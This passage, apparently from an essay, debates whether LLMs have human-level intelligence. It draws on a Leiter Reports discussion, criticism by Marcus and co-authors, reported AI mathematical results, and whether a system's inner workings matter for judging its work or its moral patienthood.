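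In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter describes a difference that looks harder to train away. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. Models learn from those opinions, so Leiter thinks they reason more like law students than like judges. But researchers could ask models to predict decisions made after their training data ends, and a model might infer the unstated reasons from the pattern of past decisions. Another participant objected that not knowing those reasons would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence.

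Some of the criticism quickly became outdated. Marcus and his co-authors played down AI solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems had stayed unsolved because they were obscure. Obscurity can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed unsolved until the proof that the Lean community blog certified in November. They also objected that such solutions mostly recombine existing techniques, which is harder to judge because much human mathematics does the same.

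Better scores alone can't answer Maudlin or Vannacci, because both want evidence about how a system produces its answers. An employer would use that evidence mainly to predict where a model will fail. If two systems would answer every question they could ever face equally well, an employer would have no reason to prefer one for the quality of its work. But one participant in the Leiter Reports discussion suggests that an important reason to ask about machine intelligence is to decide whether machines are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count. A difference that never affected an answer could still matter for that decision, for example if only one of the systems had experiences.
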